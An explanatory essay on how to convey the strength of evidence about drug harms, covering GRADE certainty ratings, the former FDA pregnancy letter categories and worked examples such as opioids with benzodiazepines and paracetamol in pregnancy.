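# How to convey the quality of evidence about drugs and medicines when the research was never done

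## What separates a known risk, a contested risk and an unstudied question?

People who ask whether a drug is safe are often told, "There is no evidence that this is harmful." This is a statement about the research, and it can be true in three quite different situations. Researchers may have looked for the harm in large studies and not found it, they may have looked only in studies too small to settle the matter, or they may not have looked at all.

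Medicine has formal methods for grading how much to trust a research finding, but for many drugs, especially illegal ones, nobody has done the research. People who take those drugs still want to know how harmful they are. Some of them ask a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next and then trained further to answer questions. A doctor or language model answering them has to convey both how harmful the drug is and how much anyone knows about it.

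Researchers could truthfully write that they found no evidence of harm after following 30,000 people or only 100, but the two studies rule out very different levels of risk. Suppose n people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury. If the true rate of the injury were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. Seeing no cases among 30,000 people therefore makes a rate above about 1 in 10,000 implausible. Seeing none among 100 people leaves room for a rate of almost 3 in 100, which would be disastrous if the injury were fatal.

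Comparisons between treatments have the same weakness. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had shown that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100, so it had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers thought worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

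Whether psychedelics (drugs such as LSD and psilocybin) cause seizures in people with epilepsy is an example of an unstudied question. No clinical trial has shown that psychedelics cause seizures, according to the review *Psychedelics, epilepsy, and seizures* (2024). But every one of those trials excluded people with a history of seizures, so the results are not evidence that the drugs are safe for someone with epilepsy.

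In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, an essay on evidence-based medicine, the physician Braithwaite (2020) calls the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" "ambiguous while seeming precise". For example, it is correct to say there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street saves lives, because nobody has run the trial. Braithwaite wants doctors to replace the phrase with one of four statements: the evidence is inconclusive and nobody knows what is best, the evidence is inconclusive but experience points a certain way, research has proved there is no benefit, or the decision is a close call that differs between patients. These are clearly better, but none is reserved for a question that nobody has studied, so "inconclusive" has to cover that as well.

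### Kinds of study

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or another treatment. With enough people, the drug is the only systematic difference between the groups, so it is the likely cause of any difference in their outcomes. *Molecular Mechanisms of Acute Drug Toxicity in Polypharmacy* (Rijavec and Rijavec, 2026), a review of the effects of combining painkillers with psychiatric drugs, describes a very small randomised trial in which twelve healthy volunteers received the opioid remifentanil with and without the nerve-pain drug pregabalin. At the highest dose, exhaled carbon dioxide, which rises as breathing weakens, increased by 10.1 mmHg on remifentanil alone and by 16.4 mmHg on both drugs.

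A laboratory study of twelve people cannot show how often patients come to harm. An observational study gets closer by comparing what happens to people who take a drug, by their own or their doctor's choice, with what happens to people who do not. Such studies can cover millions of people, but the two groups may differ in other ways, a problem epidemiologists call confounding. For example, people on several drugs are often sicker to begin with. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured.

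A case report describes what happened to one patient. *Case report* (2023), on psychedelics, describes a man who had multiple seizures after eating mushrooms with roughly 20 mg of psilocybin, but no change in his usual seizures at about half that dose. This is a good reason to ask whether psilocybin can trigger seizures. Without a comparison group, the report cannot show how often this happens, and it is weak evidence on whether the drug was responsible.

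A systematic review uses a stated method to find, appraise and combine all the studies on one question. It can show a disagreement without resolving it. Rijavec and Rijavec cite a systematic review of opioids taken with pregabalin or the related drug gabapentin. The randomised trials showed no significant increase in dangerously weak breathing, while in the observational studies the odds of it were 1.71 times as high. The observational studies varied a lot and had a substantial risk of bias, but they are closer to ordinary practice.

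### The three cases

A known risk is a harm that good evidence shows to exist and whose size is at least roughly known. The recurring example will be taking opioids (strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone) together with benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam that doctors prescribe for anxiety, insomnia and seizures).

A contested risk is a possible harm that researchers have studied, but where the results or their interpretation conflict. One example is whether taking paracetamol (acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol) during pregnancy raises the child's risk of autism. Some studies find a small association, but comparisons between siblings do not. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (2026) describes researchers' disagreement about whether comparing siblings removes a false association or hides a real one.

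An unstudied question is one that no study has addressed directly. One example is whether psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, is safe to take with lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. No trial has tested the combination, although *Drug–drug interactions involving classic psychedelics* (2023) mentions several reported seizures. *Psychedelics in the treatment of unipolar and bipolar depression* (2022) reports that recent psychedelic trials excluded patients with bipolar disorder, so the people most likely to take lithium are also missing from the research on psilocybin itself.

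These definitions leave a gap. If two small studies look for a harm and neither detects it, the results do not conflict and the question has been studied, but the risk is still not known. Reviewers also label limited evidence differently. *Calcium supplementation during pregnancy and maternal and offspring bone health* (2021) uses "insufficient published research" both for a question with no randomised trials and for a question with one decent trial and an unclear result. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries* (2023) reserves "no evidence" for empty reviews, meaning systematic reviews that searched for studies and found none that qualified. The second convention seems better for a reader who has to make a decision, since one decent trial at least limits how large the effect could be.

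### Opioids with benzodiazepines

The two drugs weaken breathing in different ways. Rijavec and Rijavec attribute the opioid's effect to receptors in the brainstem networks that generate the rhythm of breathing. When an opioid binds there, potassium channels open and calcium channels close, so the nerve cells become harder to excite and release less of the transmitter that drives the next breath. The body's response to rising carbon dioxide or falling oxygen also weakens. Benzodiazepines act on a different receptor, GABA-A, where they strengthen the brain's main inhibitory signal and make a person harder to rouse. A sleeper short of air normally breathes harder or wakes up. An opioid weakens the first response and a benzodiazepine weakens the second, and between them they also relax the upper airway and make each breath shallower.

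In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its strongest kind, on the labels of opioid painkillers, opioid cough medicines and benzodiazepines. It warns that combining opioids with benzodiazepines can cause extreme sleepiness, slowed or difficult breathing, coma and death. FDA told doctors to prescribe them together only when the alternatives are inadequate, and then at the lowest dose and for the shortest time that work. It extended the warning to alcohol and other drugs that depress the nervous system. Labels with the same warning can rest on different evidence. Here, all the studies concerned opioid painkillers, and FDA included cough medicines because their pharmacology is similar.

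The most striking figures FDA relied on come from North Carolina, where patients who received both opioids and benzodiazepines died of overdose at a rate of 7.0 per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), compared with 0.7 for patients who received opioids alone. That is about one death a year among 1,400 people, compared with one among 14,000. In a study of US veterans on opioids, the hazard ratio (which compares how fast deaths occur in two groups) was 3.86 for those with a current benzodiazepine prescription compared with those who had never had one. Higher daily benzodiazepine doses were associated with higher risk.

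The veterans who had stopped their benzodiazepine still died of overdose at 2.33 times the rate of those who had never taken one. Some may have had pills left over, but part of the excess surely arose because these patients more often had severe anxiety or problems with other drugs. If all of it did, the benzodiazepine itself would account for a factor of about 1.7 (3.86 divided by 2.33). The measured risk also fell with time. Among older and disabled Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, *Exposure-Response Association Between Concurrent Opioid and Benzodiazepine Use* (2018) reports a hazard ratio for overdose of 5.05 in the first 90 days of combined use and 1.87 in the next 90, with no excess after that among people who had not yet overdosed. Those people are a selected group, so the later figures do not show that the combination becomes safe.

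There are more serious objections. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* (2021), a critique of the clinical evidence, argues that a doctor who sees both drugs on a patient's list is more likely to diagnose an opioid overdose for that reason alone, which would inflate any count based on hospital diagnoses. The North Carolina and veterans figures count deaths and are probably less exposed to this. A recent cohort study, *Opioid-specific risk of respiratory depression in non-cancer pain* (2026), found less respiratory depression in patients who received a benzodiazepine with their opioid (hazard ratio 0.65). Doctors may avoid giving benzodiazepines to patients whose breathing already worries them, which could produce this result without any protective effect.

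None of this makes the harm itself doubtful, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the ratios alone. Pharmacologists understand how the combination acts, and the risk rises with the dose. *Effects of TPA023B, an α2/3/5GABAA subtype-selective partial allosteric modulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which more people stopped breathing on the opioid fentanyl plus the benzodiazepine midazolam than on fentanyl alone. Results in animals are more mixed, and in one study of monkeys the combined effect was modest. The risk is known, but its size is much less settled. *Predictors of Incident Benzodiazepine Co-prescription Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (2025) gives published estimates ranging from a doubling of overdose risk to a tenfold increase.

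Knowing a risk also doesn't settle what a patient should do. The systematic review *Clinical Outcomes of Benzodiazepine Prescribing for People Receiving Opioid Agonist Treatment* (2024) links benzodiazepine prescriptions to 75–90% more deaths from all causes among people who take an opioid such as methadone to treat addiction, but also found that patients prescribed benzodiazepines may stay in treatment longer.

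### Four questions inside the word "risky"

Someone who calls a drug risky may be answering any of four questions: how large the harm is, how good the evidence for it is, whether the studies agree, and whether anyone has looked for it. The table takes an invented drug and changes one answer at a time.

| Situation | How large is the harm? | How good is the evidence? | Do the studies agree? | Has anyone looked? |
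|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 users | Ten large randomised trials | Yes | Yes |
| Larger harm | 1 in 10 users | Ten large randomised trials | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker evidence | 1 in 1,000 users | Ten small observational studies | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement | 1 in 1,000 users | Ten large randomised trials | No, six detect the harm and four do not | Yes |
| No research | 1 in 1,000 users, though nobody knows it | Nothing to rate | Nothing to compare | No |

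The bottom row differs from the others in three columns at once, because without studies there is no quality to rate and no agreement to check. The harm itself doesn't depend on research, since a drug that injures one user in a thousand does so whether or not anyone has counted the injuries.

In practice the second and third questions also overlap. Certainty of evidence means how confident one can be that the true effect lies where the evidence indicates. GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an outline of the most widely used system for rating certainty, lists inconsistency between studies as a consideration alongside others such as risk of bias and imprecision, so disagreement can lower a rating even when each study is good. This is sensible for a guideline panel that needs one grade, but the reader loses some information. "Low certainty" might mean a few poor studies or a real dispute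 between good ones, and the reader has a reason to hear both sides only if there is a dispute.

The size of a harm is easier to keep separate from the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017), guidance from a group within Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews, requires writers to consider both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence when they describe a result. If a writer reports only one, readers are left to guess the other, and it becomes hard to tell a severe harm with weak evidence from a minor harm with strong evidence.

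### "I do not know" and "nobody knows"

"I do not know" and "nobody knows" are easy to confuse, but the reader should respond to them differently. If only the source lacks the answer, the reader can ask someone else, such as a pharmacist. If nobody has it, asking further will not turn up a study, and the reader has to decide from indirect evidence, such as research on similar drugs or on animals, and from how bad a wrong guess would be.

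"Nobody knows" is harder to support than it seems, because it is a claim about the entire literature. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (2026), a review of liquorice compounds and cancer drugs, distinguishes "not identified by our search" from "not reported in an identified study", which anyone can check by opening that study, and from "testable but not yet tested". It gives a date for what its search did not find, so a single paper from before that date would prove it wrong. By this standard, "no trial has tested psilocybin with lithium" means that searches up to now have not found such a trial.

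A language model that answers from its training alone has not searched for studies. A relevant study may have been missing from its training text, appeared there too rarely for the model to reproduce, or come out after training ended. If the model produces no study, that is weak evidence that none exists.

A model can mistake its own ignorance for a gap in the research, or fail to say that a gap exists, and the two mistakes do different harm. If it has no information on opioids with benzodiazepines and answers that the question is unstudied, the reader has no reason to look further and misses a boxed warning that any pharmacist could have pointed out. Someone who asks about psilocybin with lithium and is told only "I do not know" may spend an afternoon looking for a trial that does not exist, find nothing alarming, and feel reassured. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is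 "no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all.

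## What can a GRADE rating say when there are few studies or none?

GRADE, the system Cochrane requires its reviewers to use, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers use them to rate a body of studies, so by design even "very low" doesn't apply to a drug that nobody has studied. In practice, the boundary between "very low" and no rating is less clear, and where it falls depends on choices that reviewers make.

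### How reviewers reach a rating

Reviewers rate each outcome separately because the same trials can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. The Cochrane handbook's chapter on GRADE (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. The reviewers had high certainty that stockings prevent symptomless deep vein clots (about 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers instead of 10). They had moderate certainty about clots in surface veins and low certainty about swelling, which researchers measured on an unvalidated scale while knowing who wore the stockings.

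Reviewers also have to decide which claim they are rating. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, so a rating applies to a specific claim, such as "this drug prevents deaths" or "this drug prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients". In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test both kinds of claim against a meta-analysis (a calculation that pools several studies) of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 6 to 52. The whole interval is above zero, which supports the first claim, but part of it is below 10, so reviewers would lower the rating for the second. The natural threshold for claims like the second is the minimal important difference, the smallest change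 that patients consider important.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low because confounding may remain after statistical adjustment. Reviewers then check for five problems, usually lowering the rating one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as letting patients know which treatment they got or losing track of many of them. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers to compare flawed studies with sound ones before lowering the rating. For example, corticosteroids shortened hospital stays for pneumonia by 4.4 days in the flawed trials and by 1.0 day in the sound ones. The reviewers relied on the sound trials alone and did not lower the rating. If flawed studies carry more than roughly 55–65% of the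 weight in the pooled result, reviewers normally lower the rating by one level.

Inconsistency means studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means researchers studied different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question. Imprecision usually means the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, and an interval that includes both an important benefit and an important harm generally lowers the rating by two levels. Publication bias arises when researchers or companies leave unwelcome results unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive.

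Reviewers can also raise a rating that started at low. A relative risk above 2 can raise it one level, and a relative risk above 5 can raise it two, because confounding rarely produces associations that strong. Reviewers can also raise the rating for a dose-response gradient, in which higher doses go with larger effects. A gradient can also mislead. Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

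Under these rules, the hazard ratio of 3.86 for death among US veterans taking opioids with benzodiazepines is large enough to raise the rating one level, and the dose-response gradient also supports a higher rating. But if confounding explains the excess deaths among veterans who had stopped their benzodiazepine, the remaining factor of about 1.7 is too small to count as a large effect. A reviewer could reasonably rate this evidence low or moderate, even though the harm is hard to doubt. GRADE gives no separate credit for a well-understood mechanism, so a known risk can be rated lower than readers might expect.

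Researchers don't need a comparison group to show that a treatment causes a harm if that harm almost never happens without the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. Bowels rarely perforate on their own, so this is high-certainty evidence of harm from the procedure. The same reasoning wouldn't work for seizures after psilocybin in people with epilepsy, who have seizures anyway.

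### The wording of the four levels

Reviewers are supposed to turn each rating into a standard sentence. *Core GRADE 2* gives these versions for a claim about an important benefit, and reviewers adapt them for harms.

| Certainty | If the best estimate is an important effect | If the best estimate is a trivial effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Treatment has an important benefit | Treatment has little to no benefit |
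| Moderate | Treatment likely has an important benefit | Treatment likely has little to no benefit |
| Low | Treatment may have an important benefit | Treatment may have little to no benefit |
| Very low | One sentence for both cases: "We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit" | The same sentence |

Some Cochrane tables use "probably" instead of "likely". The wording differs most at very low certainty, where the sentence doesn't give the direction of the effect. Even "may", though weak, shows which way the evidence leans.

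*Core GRADE 2* and *Core GRADE 4* belong to a seven-part series that the medical journal BMJ published in 2025. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) explain that 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date. The series keeps the four levels but gives reviewers fewer choices. Reviewers now work with two thresholds, no effect and the minimal important difference, and can ignore the optional ones for moderate and large effects. They rate each study as having either low or high risk of bias. Observational evidence still starts at low certainty. Cochrane also lets reviewers start it at high if they use the newer ROBINS-I tool, but they should then normally take off two levels for confounding, which brings it back to low.

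The series also gives only two reasons for raising a rating. Cochrane lists a third, which applies when every plausible bias would have pushed the result the other way. In Core GRADE, reviewers consider the direction of bias earlier, when they decide whether to lower a rating. This matters for studies that look for a harm and don't find one.

### How "no effect" can earn a high rating

When the best estimate of a drug's effect is close to zero, Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to rate their certainty that the drug has little or no effect, rather than their certainty that it has some effect. Reviewers then lower the rating for imprecision only if the interval includes an effect large enough to matter. Without this option, an enormous trial that found almost no effect would be marked down for imprecision. Its interval would be narrow, but reviewers would have to lower the rating because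 the interval crossed zero.

One meta-analysis compared a lower blood pressure target with the standard one in seven randomised trials of 9,595 patients with cardiovascular disease. The best estimate was no difference in deaths, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000 patients. If a difference of 5 deaths per 1,000 would matter, the interval includes an important benefit and an important harm. Reviewers would lower the certainty rating by one or two levels and write that the lower target "likely has" or "may have" little or no effect on deaths.

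Another meta-analysis covered 17 trials of corticosteroids for sepsis, with 4,243 participants. The estimated effect was 3 more gut bleeds per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. If the reviewers judge that even 13 extra bleeds per 1,000 would be unimportant, and find no other problems, they can say with high certainty that corticosteroids have little or no effect on gut bleeding.

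The two intervals are almost equally wide, 20 per 1,000 for deaths and 18 for bleeds. The ratings differ because a death matters more than a bleed. Some patients would surely object to calling 13 extra bleeds unimportant, so a rating of "no effect" depends on a value judgement as well as the data. It is still far more informative than "no evidence of harm", because reviewers can give it only after researchers have looked for the harm and ruled out anything above a stated size.

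### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

This example compares autism diagnoses in children whose mothers took any paracetamol during pregnancy with those in children whose mothers took none. Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues (2026) would have accepted randomised trials for their review, *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, but all eight studies they included were observational, so the evidence starts at a rating of low. The table gives the review's main results and those of another nationwide cohort, described in CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children*. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

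| Study | Comparison | Ratio for autism (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2.48 million children | All families | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) |
| Sweden, same cohort | Siblings | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Denmark, about 64,000 children | All families | 1.19 (1.04–1.35) |
| United States, about 1,200 children | Highest third of paracetamol levels in cord blood | 3.62 (1.62–8.60) |
| Cohort described by CIDRAP | All families | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) |
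| Cohort described by CIDRAP | Siblings | 1.09 (0.91–1.27) |

Imprecision is not the main difficulty. If, for example, 20 in 1,000 unexposed children are diagnosed with autism, the Swedish sibling result would correspond to a difference of between about 1 fewer and 1 more diagnosis per 1,000, which few panels would call important. The sibling interval in the CIDRAP cohort is much wider and allows for about 5 more per 1,000.

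Publication bias is hard to judge when there are few studies. Oliveira and colleagues found no sign of it in a funnel plot, a chart that can reveal missing small studies, but they plotted only eight studies, and the Core GRADE minimum is ten.

How indirect the evidence is depends on who is asking. Most of these figures are for any use of paracetamol, so they are indirect evidence for a woman who takes it daily for months. In the Danish cohort, use for more than 20 weeks was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.89 for autism with hyperactivity symptoms. Heavier users probably had more pain, fever or infection, so this gradient may have the same kind of explanation as the one for coffee.

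Autism is slightly more common among children whose mothers took paracetamol when researchers compare different families, but the difference disappears when they compare siblings in Sweden. Researchers would expect this if genes or home circumstances that siblings share caused the association, and reviewers shouldn't lower the rating for inconsistency they can explain. That explanation holds only if the sibling comparison is sound, so the dispute depends mainly on that comparison's risk of bias.

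In *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026) review 43 studies and trust the sibling comparisons. They say in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *No evidence that paracetamol use during pregnancy causes autism* that the largest and most rigorous studies provide "strong evidence" that the drug does not cause autism.

Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, came to the other conclusion. They looked at 46 studies of autism, ADHD and other developmental problems, found that most reported a positive association, and advised pregnant women to limit their use of acetaminophen. They used the Navigation Guide, a method from environmental health in which observational evidence starts at moderate, one level above GRADE's usual starting point. They also scored each study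 from 1 (low risk of bias) to 4 (high). For autism, they gave the Swedish sibling analysis a 4 for how it measured exposure and a 3 for confounding, although sibling comparisons are meant to control for confounding. They gave the ordinary analysis of the same cohort a 1 for confounding. They rated the sibling analysis worse because siblings still differ in some ways, and, they argue, these differences can distort a comparison between siblings more than one between families.

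According to HealthDay's *Prenatal exposure to acetaminophen may affect infants brain*, one of the review's authors had served as an expert witness for plaintiffs on whether the drug causes such disorders. That is a reason to check the scoring closely. The tally of positive studies is also not very informative, because it counts a study of 1,200 children the same as one of 2.48 million.

Prada and colleagues' objection about exposure is much stronger. Midwives in the Swedish study recorded paracetamol use by only 7.5% of mothers, whereas three other Swedish studies found that 56–63% used it. Prada and colleagues infer that the records may have missed more than five in six users.

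A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 55% of mothers took paracetamol but the records showed use by only 7.5% of mothers. About half of the children recorded as unexposed would have been exposed, and a true relative risk of 1.11 would appear as about 1.05, the Swedish figure for all families. The dilution would be worse between siblings, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is likely to take it in the next. If 70% of the siblings recorded as unexposed had been exposed, a true relative risk of 1.15 would appear as about 1.04, which is still inside the sibling interval. The calculation ignores confounding and assumes that unrecorded users took as much as recorded ones. The dilution would be smaller if midwives recorded mainly the heavier users, as they may well have done.

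Prada and colleagues also argue that a sibling comparison can cancel out part of a real effect if the biological pathway runs in families. This seems less persuasive, because the comparison would hide a drug effect in this way only if paracetamol taken in one pregnancy also influenced the pathway in the other.

Under Core GRADE, when studies find no important difference, reviewers should ask which way any bias would have pushed the result. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors and patients knew who was getting it and would have been quick to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so Guyatt and colleagues see no reason to lower the rating.

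With paracetamol, bias from illness and family background would tend to exaggerate the association, while users missing from the records would shrink it. Reviewers who worry only about exaggeration could leave the claim of little or no effect at low certainty, or raise it to moderate using Cochrane's third reason. Those who think the Swedish records missed most users would lower it to very low.

Low seems the fairest rating, and the matching wording is "taking paracetamol in pregnancy may have little to no effect on autism". "Strong evidence" is too confident by GRADE's standards. The opposite claim, that paracetamol causes autism, has even weaker support. Most of the ratios are far below 2, and the only one above it comes from a small study whose interval extends down to 1.62.

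Pooling the studies does not strengthen that claim. Oliveira and colleagues calculated 18% higher odds of a diagnosis, well above the Swedish study's adjusted 5%, although Swedish children made up 97% of their total. The most likely explanation is that they pooled raw counts, which would bring back confounding that the Swedish researchers had adjusted for. They mention the sibling result in the text but leave it out of the pooled figure.

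### When there is nothing to rate

The lowest GRADE rating reviewers can give is "very low", however bad the evidence is. They can give it to a handful of case reports, but if they find no evidence at all, they have no rating to give. The standard sentences for reporting the four ratings don't include one for an outcome that nobody has studied.

Cochrane tries to keep such outcomes in its reviews. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to choose up to seven important outcomes in advance and list them all in the summary table "whether data are available or not". Otherwise the review would omit a harm that no researcher measured, and readers might assume that it doesn't happen. This is a real danger with drugs, since randomised trials often report minor side effects but not rare events such as suicide attempts. When trials don't report a rare harm, Schünemann and colleagues encourage reviewers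 to look for observational studies and to say openly if the included trials cannot answer the question.

Rows without a rating can mean different things. In the table on compression stockings, the certainty column has no grade for deaths or for clots that reached the lungs, only "See comment". According to the comments, neither event happened to any of the 2,821 people in the nine studies. That is quite informative, because by the 3/n rule a rate above about 1 in 940 is implausible. Under a footnote to the table, reviewers may call such evidence high certainty if the researchers checked properly. The row for side effects also has "See comment", but only four of the nine studies contributed to it. A reader who skims the certainty column would think these rows equally uninformative, and would see much the same thing if there had been no studies at all.

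Whether a review comes out empty also depends on what evidence the reviewers agreed to accept, so reviewers who know the same things about a drug combination can rate the evidence differently or not at all. For psilocybin with lithium, there are seizure reports but no trials. Reviewers who accept only trials would produce an empty review and give no rating, while those who accept case reports would include the seizures and rate the evidence very low. They could also include trials of psilocybin in people not taking lithium and lower the rating for indirectness.

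This makes "very low" and "no evidence" less distinct than they look. The empty review shows more accurately that there are no trials, but a reader could miss the seizures. The very low rating at least leads readers to the case reports, though they may take it to mean that somebody has investigated the question.

### What "very low" leaves out

The objection that one grade can hide a dispute between good studies also applies to "very low", a rating that can also mean there is hardly any evidence. The table shows four invented bodies of evidence on the same harm.

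| Evidence | Starting level | Levels lost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small, badly run randomised trials | High | Two for risk of bias, one for imprecision | Very low |
| Ten large observational studies that disagree | Low | One for inconsistency | Very low |
| Three case reports | Low | One for having no comparison group | Very low |
| No studies | None | None | No rating |

Someone deciding whether to take the drug would want to react differently to each row. The risk is contested in the row with ten large studies and almost unstudied in the row with three case reports. But the standard wording is the same for all three rated bodies of evidence, "We are very uncertain".

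The usual reply is that a rating was never meant to be read without its explanation. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify every rating, normally in footnotes that name the problem and often state how many levels the rating was lowered for it. Another of the handbook's examples, on giving probiotics to children who take antibiotics, shows that this can work. Four of its results are rated low. The reasons are risk of bias and imprecision for diarrhoea in older children, risk of bias and inconsistency for side effects, and imprecision and inconsistency for both the length of the illness and the number of stools a day. The footnote on side effects is especially useful because it shows that only 11 of the 16 trials reported them.

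This mostly answers the objection for a reader who has the whole table, but there are gaps. When only one study exists, Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to enter "none" under inconsistency rather than "not applicable", so a single study gets the same entry as ten studies that agree. They also advise against giving the number of studies as a reason for imprecision, so the reader has to find that number in another column. Observational evidence that starts at low can drop only one level, to very low, and further problems don't change the label after that.

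The reply also holds only if readers see the footnotes. Cochrane encourages reviewers to state the certainty in the abstract and the plain-language summary, which many more people are likely to read than the footnotes. Readers who see only "low certainty" in the standard wording can still tell which way the evidence leans. But if the rating is "very low certainty", they learn only that the reviewers have little confidence, and not whether the studies pointed towards harm, disagreed with each other, or involved three people or two million.

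## Which other scales separate the size of a risk from the evidence for it?

From 1979, FDA required most prescription drug labels to carry a letter for use in pregnancy: A, B, C, D or X. That one letter covered both how likely the drug was to harm a fetus and how much researchers knew about that risk. Some letters also covered whether the drug's benefit was worth the risk. FDA began removing the letters in 2015 because doctors often misread them.

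### The pregnancy letters

In the table, a "good" study is one that FDA would have called adequate and well-controlled.

| Letter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk in the first trimester, and nothing suggested a risk later |
| B | Animal studies found no risk and there were no good studies in women, or animal studies found harm but good studies in women did not |
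| C | Animal studies found harm and there were no good studies in women, or there were no animal studies and no good studies in women |
| D | There was evidence of harm to human fetuses, but the benefit might justify the risk |
| X | There was evidence of harm in animals or humans, and the risk clearly outweighed any benefit |

Of the five categories, C was the worst at separating risk from evidence. It included both drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and drugs that nobody had tested even in animals. According to FDA's proposal to abolish the letters, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), more than 60% of products with a letter were in category C, so for most of them a doctor couldn't tell from the letter whether there was a warning sign or no information.

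The text beneath the letter did make the distinction. If a drug had harmed animals, the label had to name the species and the dose. If nobody had tested it, the label had to say that the drug's effect on the fetus was unknown. But many doctors went by the letter alone and missed the distinction.

People also misread the letters as a scale of steadily rising risk from A to X, when categories C, D and X took account of benefit as well. If two drugs caused the same birth defect equally often, one that treated a dangerous cancer could be in category D and one that treated mild acne could be in category X. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the letters confusing and asked for written sections instead, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule (2014)*.

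The letters have been abolished, but people still misread them. *Teratogens*, a Brazilian overview that mentions their abolition, still describes them as a "progressive risk order". *Self-Medication and Safety Profile of Medicines Used among Pregnant Women*, a study from Ethiopia, found that they were still widely used there and used them to sort medicines into "probably safe" and "potentially risky", though a drug that nobody has tested belongs in neither group.

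### The written labels that replaced them

FDA's 2014 final rule, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products*, replaced the letter with a written Risk Summary. The summary must present human data first, then animal data, then any risk that the drug's mechanism suggests. If human data show a higher rate of some harm, the summary must compare it with the rate in women who have the same disease but did not take the drug, or with the rate in the general population if that figure is missing. It must also give the usual US rates of major birth defects and miscarriage, so that readers don't blame the drug for every case.

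The Risk Summary must also state when human data are missing or do not settle whether there is a risk, and when there are no animal data. This separates the two kinds of drug that shared category C. The summary could still use the same sentence for a contested risk and a risk with two small, unclear studies. Readers can tell these apart using a separate Data section, which must include positive and negative findings, the number of people studied and the limitations of the research.

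FDA estimated that a company would need about 120 hours to rewrite an existing label, compared with 40 hours if it only had to delete the letter. It put the total cost at $66.8–78.2 million over ten years, depending on the discount rate. It could not estimate the benefit, because it had no information on how better labels would affect prescribing or patients' health. FDA required the full text only for drugs approved since 30 June 2001. Older labels only had to drop the letter, which removed a misleading signal but did not add the missing information.

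### Scales with two ratings

A simpler solution is to give two short ratings instead of one. TERIS, a University of Washington database on drugs in pregnancy, rates the size of the risk to the fetus separately from the quality and quantity of the data. The risk can be rated "undetermined", and the data rating runs from none to excellent. A drug that nobody has studied would have an undetermined risk and no data, while one that many sound studies have cleared would have no apparent risk and good data.

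Databases that pharmacists use to check drug interactions often have separate ratings for how severe an interaction would be and how well researchers have documented it. Micromedex does this, and its "fair" documentation rating includes interactions that clinicians suspect on pharmacological grounds but that have poor direct evidence. Separate ratings are useful for combinations such as psilocybin with lithium, where the possible harm is serious and the evidence is thin. A single score would have to average the two, and the resulting "moderate" would describe neither accurately.

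Neither design has a rating for disagreement. An undetermined risk with good data might mean that there is a dispute, or that the harm is too rare for even large studies to measure.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates agreement separately from evidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They express the probability of an outcome on a separate scale, where "very likely" means at least 90%.

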